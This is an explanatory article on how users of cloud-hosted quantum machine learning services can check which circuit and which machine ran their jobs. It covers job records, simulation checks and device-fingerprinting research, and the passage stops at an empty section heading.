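# What users can verify in remotely hosted quantum machine learning

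## What a user sends, what comes back and who controls the steps between

Quantum machine learning is machine learning that runs part of the calculation on a quantum computer. In its most common form, a developer trains a short quantum circuit with adjustable settings, much as one trains a neural network. The developer runs the circuit on examples, measures the error in its outputs, changes the settings slightly and repeats. Few developers own the quantum computer they use. Many quantum computers need extreme cold and elaborate control equipment, so operators keep them in remote data centres and give users access through a cloud platform (Nguyen, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024, *Quantum Cloud Computing*). Training or using a model this way is called quantum machine learning as a service, or QMLaaS.

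The user sends a description of a circuit over the internet and gets back a table of numbers. Yeniaras (2026) points out in *QML-PipeGuard* that nothing links the numbers to the description. The provider (the organisation that operates the quantum computer) may have run the circuit faithfully. But the table could look much the same if the provider had run a circuit that needed fewer resources, sent the job to a different machine or kept a copy of the data. Researchers have developed several ways for users to get evidence of what the provider did. How useful each one is depends on what passes between the two sides and who handles it on the way.

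### Qubits, gates and shots

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where |a|² and |b|² are the probabilities of reading 0 and 1 and add up to one. Gates change the amplitudes a and b. A Hadamard gate takes a qubit from 0 to an equal combination of both values, a rotation gate turns the state by an angle the programmer picks, and the two-qubit CNOT gate flips one qubit if the other is 1. Two-qubit gates can entangle qubits, after which the state of the pair can't be fully described by describing each qubit separately.

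Measurement ends the run, leaving each qubit as a 0 or 1 and destroying the combination. One run followed by one measurement is a shot, and with four qubits a shot yields a string such as 0110. A user typically requests a thousand or more shots of the same circuit and receives the counts, which show how often each of the 16 possible strings came up. To get a usable output from the counts, the user scores every 0 on a given qubit as +1 and every 1 as −1, then averages the scores over all the shots. This average is the expectation value, which lies between −1 and +1.

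The average varies between runs because each shot's outcome is random. Catak, Seo and Cali (2025), in *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning*, give the variance of an estimated probability p after S shots as p(1 − p)/S. If a qubit reads 1 a tenth of the time and the user pays for 1,000 shots, the standard deviation is just under 0.01 for the estimate of p and about 0.02 for the expectation value, which equals 1 − 2p. Running four times as many shots would halve both standard deviations.

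Running more shots does not reduce the machine's own errors. *Security Aspects of Quantum Machine Learning* (Kundu and Ghosh, 2022) lists the main ones: a qubit holds its state only briefly, the pulses that carry out gates are never exact, the readout sometimes mistakes a 0 for a 1, and gates running side by side disturb each other. These errors also change unintentionally over hours and days, which engineers call drift.

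### One small classifier on its way through the service

The same two researchers trained a classifier to recognise defects in printed circuit boards, such as missing holes and short circuits. It is small enough to follow from end to end. Their later survey, *Security Concerns in Quantum Machine Learning as a Service* (Kundu and Ghosh, 2024), describes the steps such a model goes through when it runs as a service.

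The pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, but the circuit has only four qubits that each encode one number, so a conventional neural network called an autoencoder compresses each picture to four numbers. If a classical cloud does this work, its operator holds the raw pictures and, during training, the labels that name the defects. The software then scales the four numbers to fit within a full turn of 2π. Rotation angles repeat after a full turn, so without scaling, two quite different pictures could end up as the same quantum state.

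The next step is encoding, which applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit and then a rotation whose angle is one of the four numbers. The variational circuit follows, with angles that training adjusts. The example in the 2024 survey has eight such angles, along with gates that entangle the four qubits. The data is now part of the program. Anyone who can read the circuit can read the picture's features, the model's design and the current values of its trained angles, all in plain form. Only the labels are missing, and Kundu and Ghosh note that a thief at the quantum provider would have to infer them or get them from whoever calculates the training error.

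A real machine supports only a few kinds of gate and connects only certain pairs of qubits, so software has to rewrite the circuit to fit. This step, called transpilation, breaks large gates into small ones, assigns the four abstract qubits to physical ones, reroutes operations between qubits that have no direct link, and removes unnecessary operations where it can. It runs on an ordinary computer, and either the user or the provider can do it. Debus, Wendlinger and colleagues observed in *Entangled Threats* (2025) that tools exist to check whether two circuits are equivalent, but that a user can rely on them only when transpilation happens locally, under the user's control. A user who transpiles locally knows which circuit was sent but still can't be sure that the machine ran it.

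The job then waits in a queue behind other users' jobs. When its turn comes, control electronics convert the gates into microwave or laser pulses and the machine runs the shots. The user observes none of this. On Amazon's quantum service, the user's software polls for results in the background and loads them into the notebook when the task completes, according to AWS's *How Amazon Braket works*.

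The quantum provider returns a set of counts, and the remaining steps are conventional computing. The four expectation values estimated from the counts feed a small classical layer with one output per type of defect, and the largest output is the prediction. If this layer runs on the user's laptop, the quantum provider has the counts but not the prediction. Running it in a classical cloud gives that cloud's operator the prediction too. During training, a classical optimiser also compares the prediction with the label and sends out the next circuit with slightly different angles.

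After ten passes over the data, the circuit-board classifier classified 68% of the validation images correctly with three kinds of defect and 42% with six. Kundu and Ghosh were not trying to beat conventional methods, and IBM warns learners in its course on such classifiers not to expect a quantum speed-up in simple cases. Public teaching material stays at a similar scale. For example, Qiskit's *Training a Quantum Model on a Real Dataset* uses the Iris flower data and trains a classical model first for comparison.

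### How training multiplies the results taken on trust

The optimiser adjusts each angle based on which way the output moves when that angle changes. Conventional neural networks get this from backpropagation, which stores intermediate values on the way through the network and reuses them on the way back. *Evaluating analytic gradients on quantum hardware* (Schuld, Bergholm and colleagues, 2018) explains that this fails inside a quantum circuit because measuring the intermediate states disturbs the computation.

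Their paper sets out the usual substitute, the parameter-shift rule, which builds on earlier work by Mitarai and colleagues. Call the expectation value f and the angle of one rotation gate μ. Then the slope is

∂f/∂μ = ½ [ f(μ + π/2) − f(μ − π/2) ].

The rule uses two more runs of the whole circuit, one with that one angle a quarter turn higher and one with it a quarter turn lower. The slope is half the difference between the two results. For example, a single qubit that starts at 0 and rotates by μ about the X axis has expectation value cos μ, so the slope should be −sin μ. The rule gives ½[cos(μ + π/2) − cos(μ − π/2)], which equals −sin μ. The rule works because f varies as a plain sine wave in each such angle. It covers any gate whose generator (the operator that determines how the gate acts as the angle grows) has at most two distinct eigenvalues. Other gates need a different method with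 an extra qubit.

The large shift makes this practical on noisy machines. Suppose each expectation value carries a random error of 0.03, roughly what 1,000 shots give in the worst case. The parameter-shift slope is then off by about 0.02. The textbook alternative compares expectation values at two nearly equal angles, say 0.01 apart, and divides the difference by 0.01. This also divides the random error by 0.01, giving an error above 4 in a quantity that never exceeds 1.

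Computing the slopes this way takes two circuit runs per angle for each training example. If the eight-angle circuit were trained on the 1,400 training pictures from the circuit-board study, each picture would need 16 shifted runs plus one unshifted run for the current output. That makes 23,800 runs per pass and 238,000 over ten passes, or 238 million shots at 1,000 shots per run. Simultaneous perturbation shifts all the angles at once and needs only two runs per picture, or about 28,000 over ten passes, but the slopes are noisier.

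The user accepts the result of every one of those runs on the provider's word. If one of the two shifted values is wrong, the slope is wrong by half as much. The optimiser uses that slope to update the angle, and all later circuits start from the new angle, so a false result early in training can't be corrected later just by deleting it. Testing the finished model on held-out pictures shows how well it performs, but Yeniaras argues that a substituted circuit can pass such a test. By the end of the first pass, the quantum provider has also received the features of every training picture several times, along with the angles at each step.

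### Five parties and where each one's trust boundary lies

Real services split the roles of user and provider, each treated so far as a single party, among several organisations. Each organisation has a different trust boundary, the point past which it has to rely on another party's conduct because it can neither observe nor control what happens there.

| Party | What it does | What it has to take on trust |
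|---|---|---|
| End customer | Sends an input, receives an answer | Everything after the upload, including whether the advertised model gave the answer |
| Model owner | Designs and trains the circuit, offers it to customers | Which machine ran the circuit, whether it ran as written, who read it |
| Classical cloud | Reduces the data, processes the counts | Whether the counts came from the circuit it passed on |
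| Quantum cloud | Accepts jobs, manages access and queues | What happens in the hardware maker's building, if it resells access |
| Hardware maker | Builds the machine and often runs it | Whether the circuit that arrives is the one the user wrote |

Amazon Braket is an example of the lower half of the table. AWS (2026) describes it as a single point of access to machines from AQT, IonQ, IQM, Rigetti and QuEra. According to AWS's *Security of Amazon Braket Hardware Providers*, these companies process the customer's circuit and its data in facilities that AWS does not operate. AWS says that it anonymises the content and passes on only what the processing requires. This keeps the customer's identity from the hardware maker, but the circuit must still arrive in readable form for the machine to run it. For a Braket user, "the provider" is therefore two organisations, and a promise from one does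 not bind the other.

IBM's *Singularity Machine Learning* describes a ready-made classifier that the software company Multiverse Computing offers on IBM's platform, in beta, to customers on certain plans. The classifier combines conventional ensemble methods with quantum optimisation. According to IBM's instructions, the customer uploads training, validation and test sets to the function's storage, picks settings such as the number of circuit layers and the quantum machine, and runs one command to train and another to predict. The customer never writes a circuit, so they can't use any check that starts from a circuit the user wrote and sent, though Multiverse might be able to.

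### Why the user cannot look inside

Someone who doubts the output of an ordinary program can log its intermediate values to see where it went wrong. A user can't do this with a quantum program because, under the no-cloning theorem, proved in 1982, no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring the state partway through destroys it and ruins the run. The user can ask for a shortened circuit that stops at the point in question, but the same provider runs that circuit and reports its counts.

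Repeating the job doesn't help much either. Even if the provider runs the circuit honestly both times, two runs of 1,000 shots will almost never return identical counts, so the user can't compare them bit for bit like ordinary files. The user can only compare the counts statistically with the output the circuit should have given.

For the circuit-board classifier, that answer is easy to get. Four qubits have 16 amplitudes, which a laptop can calculate instantly. But the number doubles with each added qubit, and at 50 qubits it passes 10¹⁵. The circuits that might justify renting a quantum computer are those whose correct output nobody can calculate independently. Small examples therefore show how a checking method works, but they are a poor guide to how much users need it.

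Noise makes it hard to identify the cause of a wrong result, even when the user knows the correct answer. Suppose the ideal expectation value is +0.80 and the service returns +0.70 after 1,000 shots. The random error is about 0.02, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But a machine overdue for calibration, a worse machine than the one the user chose, or a deliberate change to the circuit could have produced the gap, and the user cannot tell which from the number alone. A user can set a tolerance and reject whatever falls outside it. Yeniaras does this but concedes that the method cannot distinguish an unusually large drift from an attack. A tolerance wide enough to accept results from an honest provider's machine when it performs poorly also leaves room for small tampering when the machine performs well.

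### What a provider might do

Debus and colleagues come from a German applied research institute, a consultancy, Germany's information security office and AQT, which makes hardware offered on Braket. They sorted the published attacks on quantum machine learning into a "kill chain", a security term for the stages an intruder goes through. Their chain has five stages: gathering information, gaining a foothold, manipulating the model, keeping hidden control, and stealing something or doing damage. The attackers include data suppliers, other customers sharing the machine, rogue employees and strangers who only query the finished model. Debus and colleagues also complain that many papers never state what access the attacker is assumed to have.

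Two assumptions about the provider cover most cases. An honest-but-curious provider runs every job correctly but tries to learn the data or the model from what it processes. A malicious provider may deviate from its instructions in any way, including by returning invented numbers. A defence against one can be useless against the other, because a provider that cannot read the data can still return a wrong answer, and a provider that proves its answer is correct may still have copied the data.

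Both assumptions involve an obvious financial motive. When Kundu and Ghosh wrote their survey in August 2024, IBM charged $1.60 per second of quantum processor time, about 2,300 times the price of a second on a fast graphics chip. At these rates, a provider can save money by using cheaper hardware than the customer paid for, and anyone who copies a trained model avoids paying to train it.

A user who wants to rule all of this out has five separate questions to ask.

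1. Was it this circuit? The provider may have run a substitute that gives similar answers on the inputs the user happens to test.
2. Was it on this machine? A rerouted job can run exactly as written and still come back worse, because another processor has different noise.
3. Was it with this model? This is mainly the end customer's question, since a model owner can advertise one set of trained angles and serve another.
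4. Is the result untampered? The right circuit on the right machine proves little if someone alters the counts before they reach the user.
5. Did anyone copy the inputs? The data, the design and the trained angles all travel in the circuit, and theft changes nothing in the counts. No test of the results can detect it, so a user who does not trust the provider has to prevent the copying before the job leaves the building.

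## What IBM Quantum and Amazon Braket show their users

Both platforms return a job record along with the measurement counts. For most users, this record is the only information they get about which circuit ran and on which machine.

### The record that comes with a job

Each Amazon Braket result includes a task identifier, a device identifier and the number of shots. It may also include creation and end times, a status and the reason for any failure. As of June 2026, AWS's *braket.task_result.task_metadata_v1 module* defined these fields and had none for a signature. As of July 2026, IBM's job interface had fields for the processor's name, the session and the identifier of the calibration used. IBM's *MetadataModel*, in a development version from June 2026, adds timing for each chunk of a program that ran.

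Some users also get the transpiled circuit back. For machines made by AQT, Braket returns a compiled program, which AWS's *Source code for braket.task_result.aqt_metadata_v1* (June 2026) describes as the program executed on the processor. The company qBraid, which passes its customers' jobs on to Braket, explains in *Amazon Braket* (July 2026) that the compiler treats each job separately, using the machine's calibration at that moment, so two identical circuits may be placed on different physical qubits. It advises users who need a fixed placement to check the compiled program after every run, or to use exact-circuit execution through their own AWS account. But the compiled program is a text file written by a compiler, and it doesn't prove that the processor carried out those steps.

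Calibration data are the operator's own measurements of its machine, such as how often each gate fails. Malarchick (2026), in *Measuring Control-Plane Openness in Near-Term Quantum Computing*, graded what thirteen vendors published as of 1 May 2026. Malarchick rated IBM "partial" on calibration data because anyone with an account can fetch the figures, but IBM keeps no regular archive. None of the thirteen earned "open", which requires publication on a documented schedule with access to past data. A user who may want to dispute a result later should save the figures on the day of the run.

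| Item | Where it comes from | What the user can establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Job identifier | Provider's assertion | Nothing about the run, though it helps in a dispute |
| Device name | Provider's assertion | Nothing directly; fingerprints built from device properties try to fill this gap |
| Timestamps | Provider's assertion | That they fall between sending and receipt on the user's own clock |
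| Calibration data | Provider's measurements of its own machine | Whether small test circuits give similar error rates, if the provider reports those honestly |
| Transpiled circuit | Provider's compiler, or the user's if transpilation is local | Whether it is equivalent to the circuit sent |
| Raw counts | Provider's report of its measurements | Whether they add up to the number of shots and fit a simulation |

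The user measures none of these items. First-hand, they have only a copy of the circuit that left their computer and two readings of their own clock. A signature would improve the record a little, because the provider couldn't later deny issuing it, but the signed statements could still be false.

### What users can still control

IBM used to let users shape the microwave pulses that carry out each gate, so they could probe a qubit directly instead of relying on the operator's calibration. IBM (2024) announced on 7 November 2024 that it would end pulse control, and IBM's *Latest updates* records that it was removed from all IBM processors on 3 February 2025. IBM replaced it with fractional gates, which rotate qubits by an angle the user picks, and says most people who used pulse control wanted it for this purpose. But the new gates don't let users shape the pulses, and in November 2024 they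 didn't work with some of IBM's error-mitigation tools.

Malarchick lists three other makers, Rigetti, IQM and QuEra, as still offering open pulse-level access in May 2026, while IonQ exposes only its native gates (the basic operations its hardware carries out). AWS's *Construct circuits in the SDK* said in May 2026 that pulse-level work was possible on "certain QPUs" (quantum processing units) on Braket.

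A survey of web pages like Malarchick's goes out of date quickly. Malarchick grades Oxford Quantum Circuits as open because users could control pulses on its Lucy machine through Braket, but AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Braket Developer Guide* (2026) shows that Braket dropped Lucy on 28 June 2024. Malarchick also had an AI assistant repeat the grading from the cited pages 39 days after the cutoff. For 35 of the 70 grades, the cited page was dead or did not contain enough information to decide. The assistant reached the same grade in 29 of the other 35 cases. The definitions seem to work reasonably well, but the public evidence for the grades is thin.

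Braket offers three other kinds of control:

- **Choice of physical qubits.** AWS introduced this for Rigetti's machine in November 2020, and its May 2026 instructions still explain how to allocate qubits by hand.
- **Exact-circuit execution.** The user marks a circuit "verbatim" and the compiler leaves it alone. In March 2026, AWS's *Verbatim compilation with OpenQASM 3.0* said that Rigetti users could protect all or part of a circuit and IonQ users only a whole one.
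- **Reserved time.** Since November 2023 customers have been able to book an entire machine for a period, and AWS revised its instructions for reservations in February 2026.

All three limit what an honest provider will do. A verbatim circuit rules out the compiler as an innocent explanation for a strange result, so the result is easier to interpret. A reservation keeps other customers off the machine, but the operator still runs it.

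AWS also retires machines, after which nobody can rerun an old job on the same hardware to check it. When AWS launched reservations, it named IonQ's Aria, QuEra's Aquila and Rigetti's Aspen-M-3 as the machines on offer. It has since retired Aspen-M-3 (September 2024) and both Aria machines (October 2025 and March 2026). Rigetti's Ankaa-2 was available for less than five months, from August 2024 to January 2025. A newer machine from the same maker may not run the same compiled circuit. Rigetti's Cepheus, for example, uses a different two-qubit gate from the company's earlier processors, according to AWS's *Amazon Braket adds support for Rigetti's 108-qubit Cepheus QPU* (2026), dated 7 April.

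### What the terms and audits promise

Braket's hardware makers receive customers' circuits. Under AWS's service terms, last updated on 11 May 2026, anyone who uses a third-party machine authorises AWS to transfer their content to its operator. The same terms let AWS discontinue a hardware provider's service at any time, with notice "where practicable". If a customer uses Braket through qBraid, a third organisation is involved in addition to AWS and the hardware operator.

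In September 2026, AWS said that the hardware makers decrypt data only for processing, may not store circuits or use them for any other purpose, and undergo periodic audits. But a customer can't see whether a hardware maker follows these rules.

AWS (2023) announced that Braket had been added to its SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The audit excluded the quantum hardware makers because AWS doesn't fully control them. AWS instead applies its own controls and audits to them, derived from the SOC 2 list. The 2023 report covered security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. AWS's announcement did not list the framework's fifth category, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. That category is the closest to a user's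 worry about a wrong or substituted result.

AWS's *Amazon Braket Service Level Agreement* (2022), dated 4 May, guarantees even less about results. It covers only the uptime of Braket's classical simulators, with a target of 99.9% a month, and the quantum machines have no such agreement. AWS counts a request as an error if it returns one of two server error codes, so a simulator that returned wrong numbers on time would still meet the agreement.

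IBM's promises are also about storage and transmission. In July 2026 IBM said that it encrypts stored data, keeps undeleted data for three years while the user remains a customer, and lets an account's managers delete individual jobs. IBM also encrypts data in transit, but makes customers responsible for keeping personal and regulated data out of the service. A hospital that wanted to train a classifier on patient records would face this restriction even if it trusted IBM.

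None of these documents offers attestation (signed evidence from trusted hardware about what is running) or any way for a customer to verify that a circuit ran. Some vendor may sell this privately, but IBM's and Braket's public terms in mid-2026 do not include it. Malarchick's reproducibility grades are consistent with this. No vendor in the survey meets all three requirements for "Open", which are versioned calibration data, results that carry information about their origin, and a published commitment to keep the hardware stable.

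### Whether QMLaaS is already on sale

Some researchers describe QMLaaS as an existing market and others as a future one, but they are often writing about different products.

Quantum machine learning as a service (QMLaaS) exists today in the sense that customers can buy circuit execution, which Braket has sold since August 2020. The customer brings a model, rents time on the machine and does the training. AWS's *Amazon Braket FAQs* (July 2026) also mention pre-built algorithms, but users still have to run these on a chosen machine.

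Neither company's documentation lists a pre-trained quantum model that customers can query, for example by sending a picture and getting back a label. The closest thing is Multiverse's beta classifier on IBM's platform, which customers have to train themselves. A model owner could build a pre-trained service on top of either platform, but its customers would have fewer checks available than the owner has.

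### Checks that a user can make alone

Most users already measure accuracy on held-out data, which reveals large failures, such as a picture classifier dropping from 68% accuracy to 30%. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the true accuracy is 68%, the accuracy measured on 100 test pictures has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, so a five-point loss could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 pictures the standard error falls to about half a point, but the user has to pay for all those runs. Accuracy also depends only on which output is largest. The expectation values behind it can shift considerably without changing any labels, so a substituted circuit could pass an accuracy test.

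Circuits with known answers test the machine more directly. A Hadamard gate followed by a CNOT should give 00 about half the time and 11 the other half, so any 01 or 10 is an error. Larger tests are easy to make because a laptop can compute the output of a circuit built only from Hadamard gates, CNOTs and quarter-turn rotations, even for hundreds of qubits. A user can often set all the angles in a variational circuit to quarter turns and get a test with the same layout as the real model.

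The provider can read the circuits, so it can recognize the tests. Suppose it tampers with one job in ten at random, and the user can detect tampering in any test job. Twenty test jobs would then expose the provider with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the provider first looks for circuits made of quarter turns, as the tests are, and runs those correctly, the probability is zero. It could also fake the results of the two-qubit test by tossing a coin.

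Local simulation gets around this, because the user can wait for the results before deciding which jobs to check. The real jobs serve as the tests, so there are no separate test jobs for the provider to recognise. If one job in a hundred is false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false job. The user will notice it only if the change is larger than the machine's normal noise.

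The difficulty is memory. An exact simulation stores one amplitude for every possible string of bits, and each amplitude is a complex number that usually takes 16 bytes. For n qubits that makes

memory = 16 × 2ⁿ bytes.

Storing the full state of 30 qubits in a classical simulation takes about 17 GB of memory, slightly more than many laptops have. Forty qubits take about 18 TB, and fifty take about 18 PB, or 18 million GB. Halving the precision of the numbers halves the memory, which makes room for one more qubit.

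Noise makes a quantum computer harder to simulate. To predict the full effect of noise exactly, a simulator usually stores a density matrix, a table with 4ⁿ entries for n qubits. AWS's managed simulator of this kind, introduced in May 2021, handles at most 17 qubits, and at that size the table takes about 275 GB at 16 bytes per entry. The user also needs to know how noisy the machine is, and those figures come from the provider's calibration data. A dishonest provider could overstate the noise so that wrong results would pass as noisy ones.

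A classical computer can still simulate many circuits with 50 or more qubits, because their states can be described without the full list of amplitudes. For 50 qubits in a row, any cut divides the row into two parts, and the state is a sum of χ terms, each combining one state of the left part with one state of the right. Without entanglement across the cut, χ is 1, and each CNOT that crosses the cut can at most double it. A matrix product state describes n qubits with about 2nχ² numbers. If no more than ten CNOTs cross any cut, χ is at most 1,024 and the state fits in about 1.7 GB instead of 18 PB.

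That example is still exact. The approximate version drops the smallest terms in each sum, which lets it handle circuits with more entangling gates, and tracks how much it has dropped. To check a noisy machine, it only has to be more accurate than that machine. Matrix product states belong to a wider family called tensor networks, and AWS has offered a tensor-network simulator for larger circuits since December 2020.

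Quantum machine learning models often allow another shortcut, because they read out single qubits. In a five-layer circuit where each layer joins separate pairs of neighbouring qubits in a row, the value of one qubit can depend on at most ten qubits. The user can ignore the rest, even on a 108-qubit machine. The shortcuts fail for deep circuits that entangle many qubits strongly, because χ can then grow to 2²⁵ in the middle of a 50-qubit row.

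Even when a simulation confirms that the results are correct, it doesn't show the user whether a quantum computer produced them. The provider can run the same simulation, add some plausible noise, return counts that pass the check, and bill the user for quantum hardware it didn't use.

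## Identifying the machine that ran the job

A provider can save money without simulating the job, by running the circuit as written on a worse quantum processor than the one the customer chose. *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (Mutolo, Dubourg and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this could happen. A usually honest operator with a long queue for its best machine may move some jobs to a cheaper one. Or the operator may be honest, but a reseller charges for a good machine and buys time on a poor one.

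To identify the machine that ran a job, a user has to recognise the processor from its behaviour. A device fingerprint is a pattern of measured noise or physical properties that differs from one processor to the next. Someone first enrols the device by measuring it when its identity is certain and storing the result. Later, the user measures again and compares the results. This works only if the pattern differs between machines by much more than it drifts on a single machine.

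### Qubit frequencies

Each qubit in an IBM processor responds to microwaves at its own frequency, near 5 GHz. The frequency depends on the dimensions of the qubit's Josephson junction, a component a few hundred nanometres across, and manufacturers can't make two junctions exactly alike. *Fast Fingerprinting of Cloud-based NISQ Quantum Computers* (Smith, Viszlai and colleagues, 2022) examines whether these differences in frequency can be used to identify a machine. (NISQ, for "noisy intermediate-scale quantum", describes today's machines.) The study uses 11,544 daily calibration records from 25 IBM machines, with the longest series covering about two and a half years.

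Most properties in the records were no use. How long a qubit held its state varied about as much over time on one qubit as it did between qubits, and so did readout errors. Frequencies stayed nearly constant, apart from occasional jumps. Smith and colleagues therefore took the list of a machine's qubit frequencies as its fingerprint and defined the distance between two fingerprints as

distance = (number of qubits whose frequencies differ by more than a threshold) / (number of qubits).

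Smith and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of qubit frequencies as the share of qubits whose frequencies differ by more than a threshold. They set the threshold by taking each qubit's largest frequency change across calibrations and averaging over all qubits and machines. On a 27-qubit processor, two qubits over the threshold would give a distance of 0.07, and 25 would give 0.93. Across eight 27-qubit machines and 100 calibrations, the distances were low for the same machine on different days and high for different machines on the same day. But Smith and colleagues don't report identification accuracy, so readers can't tell from the study how often the method would name the wrong machine.

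To measure a frequency, the user sweeps the qubit with microwave pulses and finds the frequency at which it responds most strongly. This requires pulse control, which IBM withdrew in February 2025. A user can instead take the frequencies from IBM's calibration data, but the fingerprint then depends on IBM reporting them accurately. Technicians can also shift a qubit's frequency with a laser, after which somebody has to enrol the machine again. The method does not work on every kind of hardware. In neutral-atom machines such as QuEra's, the qubits are physically identical atoms, so any fingerprint would have to come from the lasers or the glass cell around the atoms.

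In *Building Trust in the Quantum Cloud with Physical Unclonable Functions*, Tonekaboni, Gokhale and Smith (2025) turn the frequencies into a cryptographic key. A physical unclonable function is a component whose manufacturing flaws give it a response to a given challenge that no copy could reproduce. Here the challenge is a request for the frequencies and the response is a key. The software subtracts the manufacturer's target frequency from each reading, rounds the difference and joins the results into a string of bits. Because two readings are never quite equal, a fuzzy extractor then corrects small differences using public helper data.

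On IBM's five-qubit Manila processor, readings from ten calibrations all gave the same 240-bit key, with the extractor set to tolerate 8 wrong bits out of 120. The evidence that different machines give different keys comes mostly from simulation. Tonekaboni and colleagues simulated 1,000 nine-qubit processors and found that the keys typically differed in about half their bits, as unrelated keys should.

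For larger machines, the user picks a small set of qubits as the challenge, for example 7 out of 127. There are about 89 billion such sets, but every answer depends on the same 127 qubit frequencies. Anyone who has those frequencies and the helper data can work out any of the keys without using the machine, and the provider has the frequencies. The scheme could stop an outsider from impersonating the provider, as long as the frequencies stay secret, but the provider could still answer for a machine that it didn't use.

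### Error patterns and measurement curves

Mutolo and colleagues wanted a fingerprint that comes with the user's own job. They get it from quantum error correction, which spreads one logical qubit over several physical ones and adds more qubits to check them. In the simplest code, three data qubits should hold the same value. One check qubit records whether the first two match, and another records whether the last two do. If only the first check fails, the first qubit has flipped; if both fail, the middle one has. The check results, called syndromes, locate the error without revealing the shared value. A computation that uses error correction produces syndromes anyway, and because errors depend on a machine's flaws, each machine produces its own mix of syndromes.

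The team ran a tiny error-corrected circuit, a single logical bit flip, on five IBM machines over several days. They trained a small neural network on about 540,000 shots to identify the machine that produced each one. For a single shot it was right about 30% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Taking the most frequent prediction across a job's many shots is more accurate. If the wrong predictions spread evenly, the true machine gets about 150 predictions out of 500 and each of the others about 88. At first they did not spread evenly, and two of the machines needed nearly 10,000 shots to reach 90% accuracy. After the team reweighted the training, accuracy with 500 shots passed 99% for all five machines.

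Smith and colleagues rejected error rates as a fingerprint, but they tested them differently. They compared individual properties, one qubit at a time, over long periods, while Mutolo and colleagues combined the errors of many qubits over days and only had to choose among five machines.

The long-term results are weaker. Accuracy on single shots held steady for four days, through several recalibrations. In a separate test, a model trained on the first two days and tested on the tenth, with 40 shots at a time, was 72% to 89% accurate depending on the error-correcting code, compared with 33% for guessing. In another run, a network trained on one day's data was right only half the time six days later. Adding a second day of training data raised that to 64%, but a user would still have to keep collecting new data to retrain the network.

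The method needs only ordinary gates, so the loss of pulse control doesn't affect it. But the circuit must use error correction, which small variational circuits like the circuit-board classifier lack. Adding it would multiply the number of qubits, so the fingerprint would no longer come without overhead. The method is better suited to the machines that quantum computing companies hope to sell later than to most of the quantum machine learning that people run now.

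Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints*, published in June, use separate test circuits instead. They run four experiments on a chain of five neighbouring qubits:

- put a qubit into an equal combination of 0 and 1, wait, and see how its state has shifted
- exchange the states of two neighbouring qubits by varying amounts
- flip a qubit up to 100 times in a row, so that small gate errors build up
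- entangle all five qubits and watch the entanglement decay.

Each experiment gives a curve. Earlier methods fitted a formula to the curves and kept a few numbers, but Ma and colleagues keep every point and its scatter, 1,468 numbers in all. They compress these to 119 and measure how far a new reading lies from each enrolled machine, in units of that machine's normal variation (the Mahalanobis distance). They attribute the reading to the nearest machine.

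The researchers tested two processors on the Chinese TianYan cloud and one in their own laboratory over about three weeks. After training on the earliest 70% of the readings, the method correctly identified the machine for all 50 remaining readings. This is a good result, but the test was small. Even if the readings were independent, 50 successes in a row would be compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. TianYan-287 had only seven test readings, and their average distance from the machine's enrolled pattern was 13.3, up from 5.8 in training, mostly because of one extreme reading.

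A score shows how close each decision was:

confidence = 1 − (distance to the claimed machine) / (distance to the nearest other machine).

A score near 1 indicates a safe identification, and a score below 0 means the reading more closely resembles a different machine's. The median was 0.77 for the laboratory processor but only 0.33 for TianYan-287. Testing the qubits and qubit pairs one at a time also takes nearly 12 million shots per fingerprint, about half of what one training pass of the circuit-board classifier would need.

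The method's main weakness for catching a substitution is that it assumes every machine is already enrolled. It would match a reading from an unknown processor to the nearest enrolled machine, and might accept it. Ma and colleagues also tried checking each machine separately, accepting a reading only if its distance from that machine's pattern was within a cut-off. Without added noise, this version accepted 16% of readings from other machines as TianYan-176 and rejected 57% of genuine readings from TianYan-287. A user worried about a cheap processor they have never seen is in roughly this position, so the 100% figure is of little use to them.

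### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

Even a perfect match shows only that a known machine ran the identifying circuits. The four curve experiments always follow the same sequence, so a provider could recognise them as easily as quarter-turn test circuits and send only those experiments to the right machine. Mutolo and colleagues call this a routing attack. Ma and colleagues suggest making it harder by randomising the experiments or adding dummy measurements.

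This trick doesn't work against syndromes, because they come from the same shots as the answer. But the provider writes the table that contains both, so it could save the syndromes from a genuine run on the good machine and attach them to answers from the bad one. Training makes this easier, since it repeats the same circuit layout thousands of times with slightly different angles.

Genuine syndromes also reveal little about what the machine computed. When Mutolo and colleagues changed the starting state of the logical qubit, the network's accuracy stayed about the same. This helps the network recognise a machine whatever the job is, but it also suggests that the fingerprint might look normal if the provider ran a different circuit on the right machine.

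A provider might also forge a fingerprint. Mutolo and colleagues report that Pirnay and colleagues forged the signatures of an earlier kind of quantum physical unclonable function, built from single-qubit gates, by fitting simple polynomials to its output statistics. Mutolo and colleagues expect syndromes to be harder to forge because real noise depends partly on a device's history, which simulators struggle to reproduce. But their test circuits, a bit flip and a CNOT with error correction around them, use only Clifford gates, which are easy to simulate, so a forger would only have to reproduce the noise realistically.

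Ma and colleagues tested forgery by considering an attacker who knows everything about the identification software and alters a real reading from one machine to resemble another's. When the attacker could shift every number by up to 1.5 times its ordinary spread in the training data, between 90% and 100% of the forgeries passed, even with a check for suspiciously low confidence. When the attacker changed only 200 of the 1,468 numbers, none passed. They argue that large coordinated changes would probably be visible in the raw curves. But a provider that owns both the bad machine and the good one can measure the good one and send its real curves.

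The first enrolment is the hardest part to secure. If the provider substitutes a worse machine from the start, the user enrols that machine and it passes every later check. Mutolo and colleagues assume that the user, or someone the user trusts, has honest access during enrolment. This is plausible when the suspect is a reseller, because the hardware maker can supply the reference, but much less plausible when the suspect is the maker.

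For users who can't get a trusted reference, Mutolo and colleagues also tried sorting jobs into groups with similar syndromes, without knowing which machine ran each job. The groups matched the real machines well, scoring 0.825 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Grouping can show that the machine has changed but can't identify it, so it catches a provider only if the provider was honest at least once. A fingerprint may also change for a legitimate reason, such as a repair, and the user then has to enrol the machine again, trusting the provider that it's the same one.

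### Splitting the shots between machines

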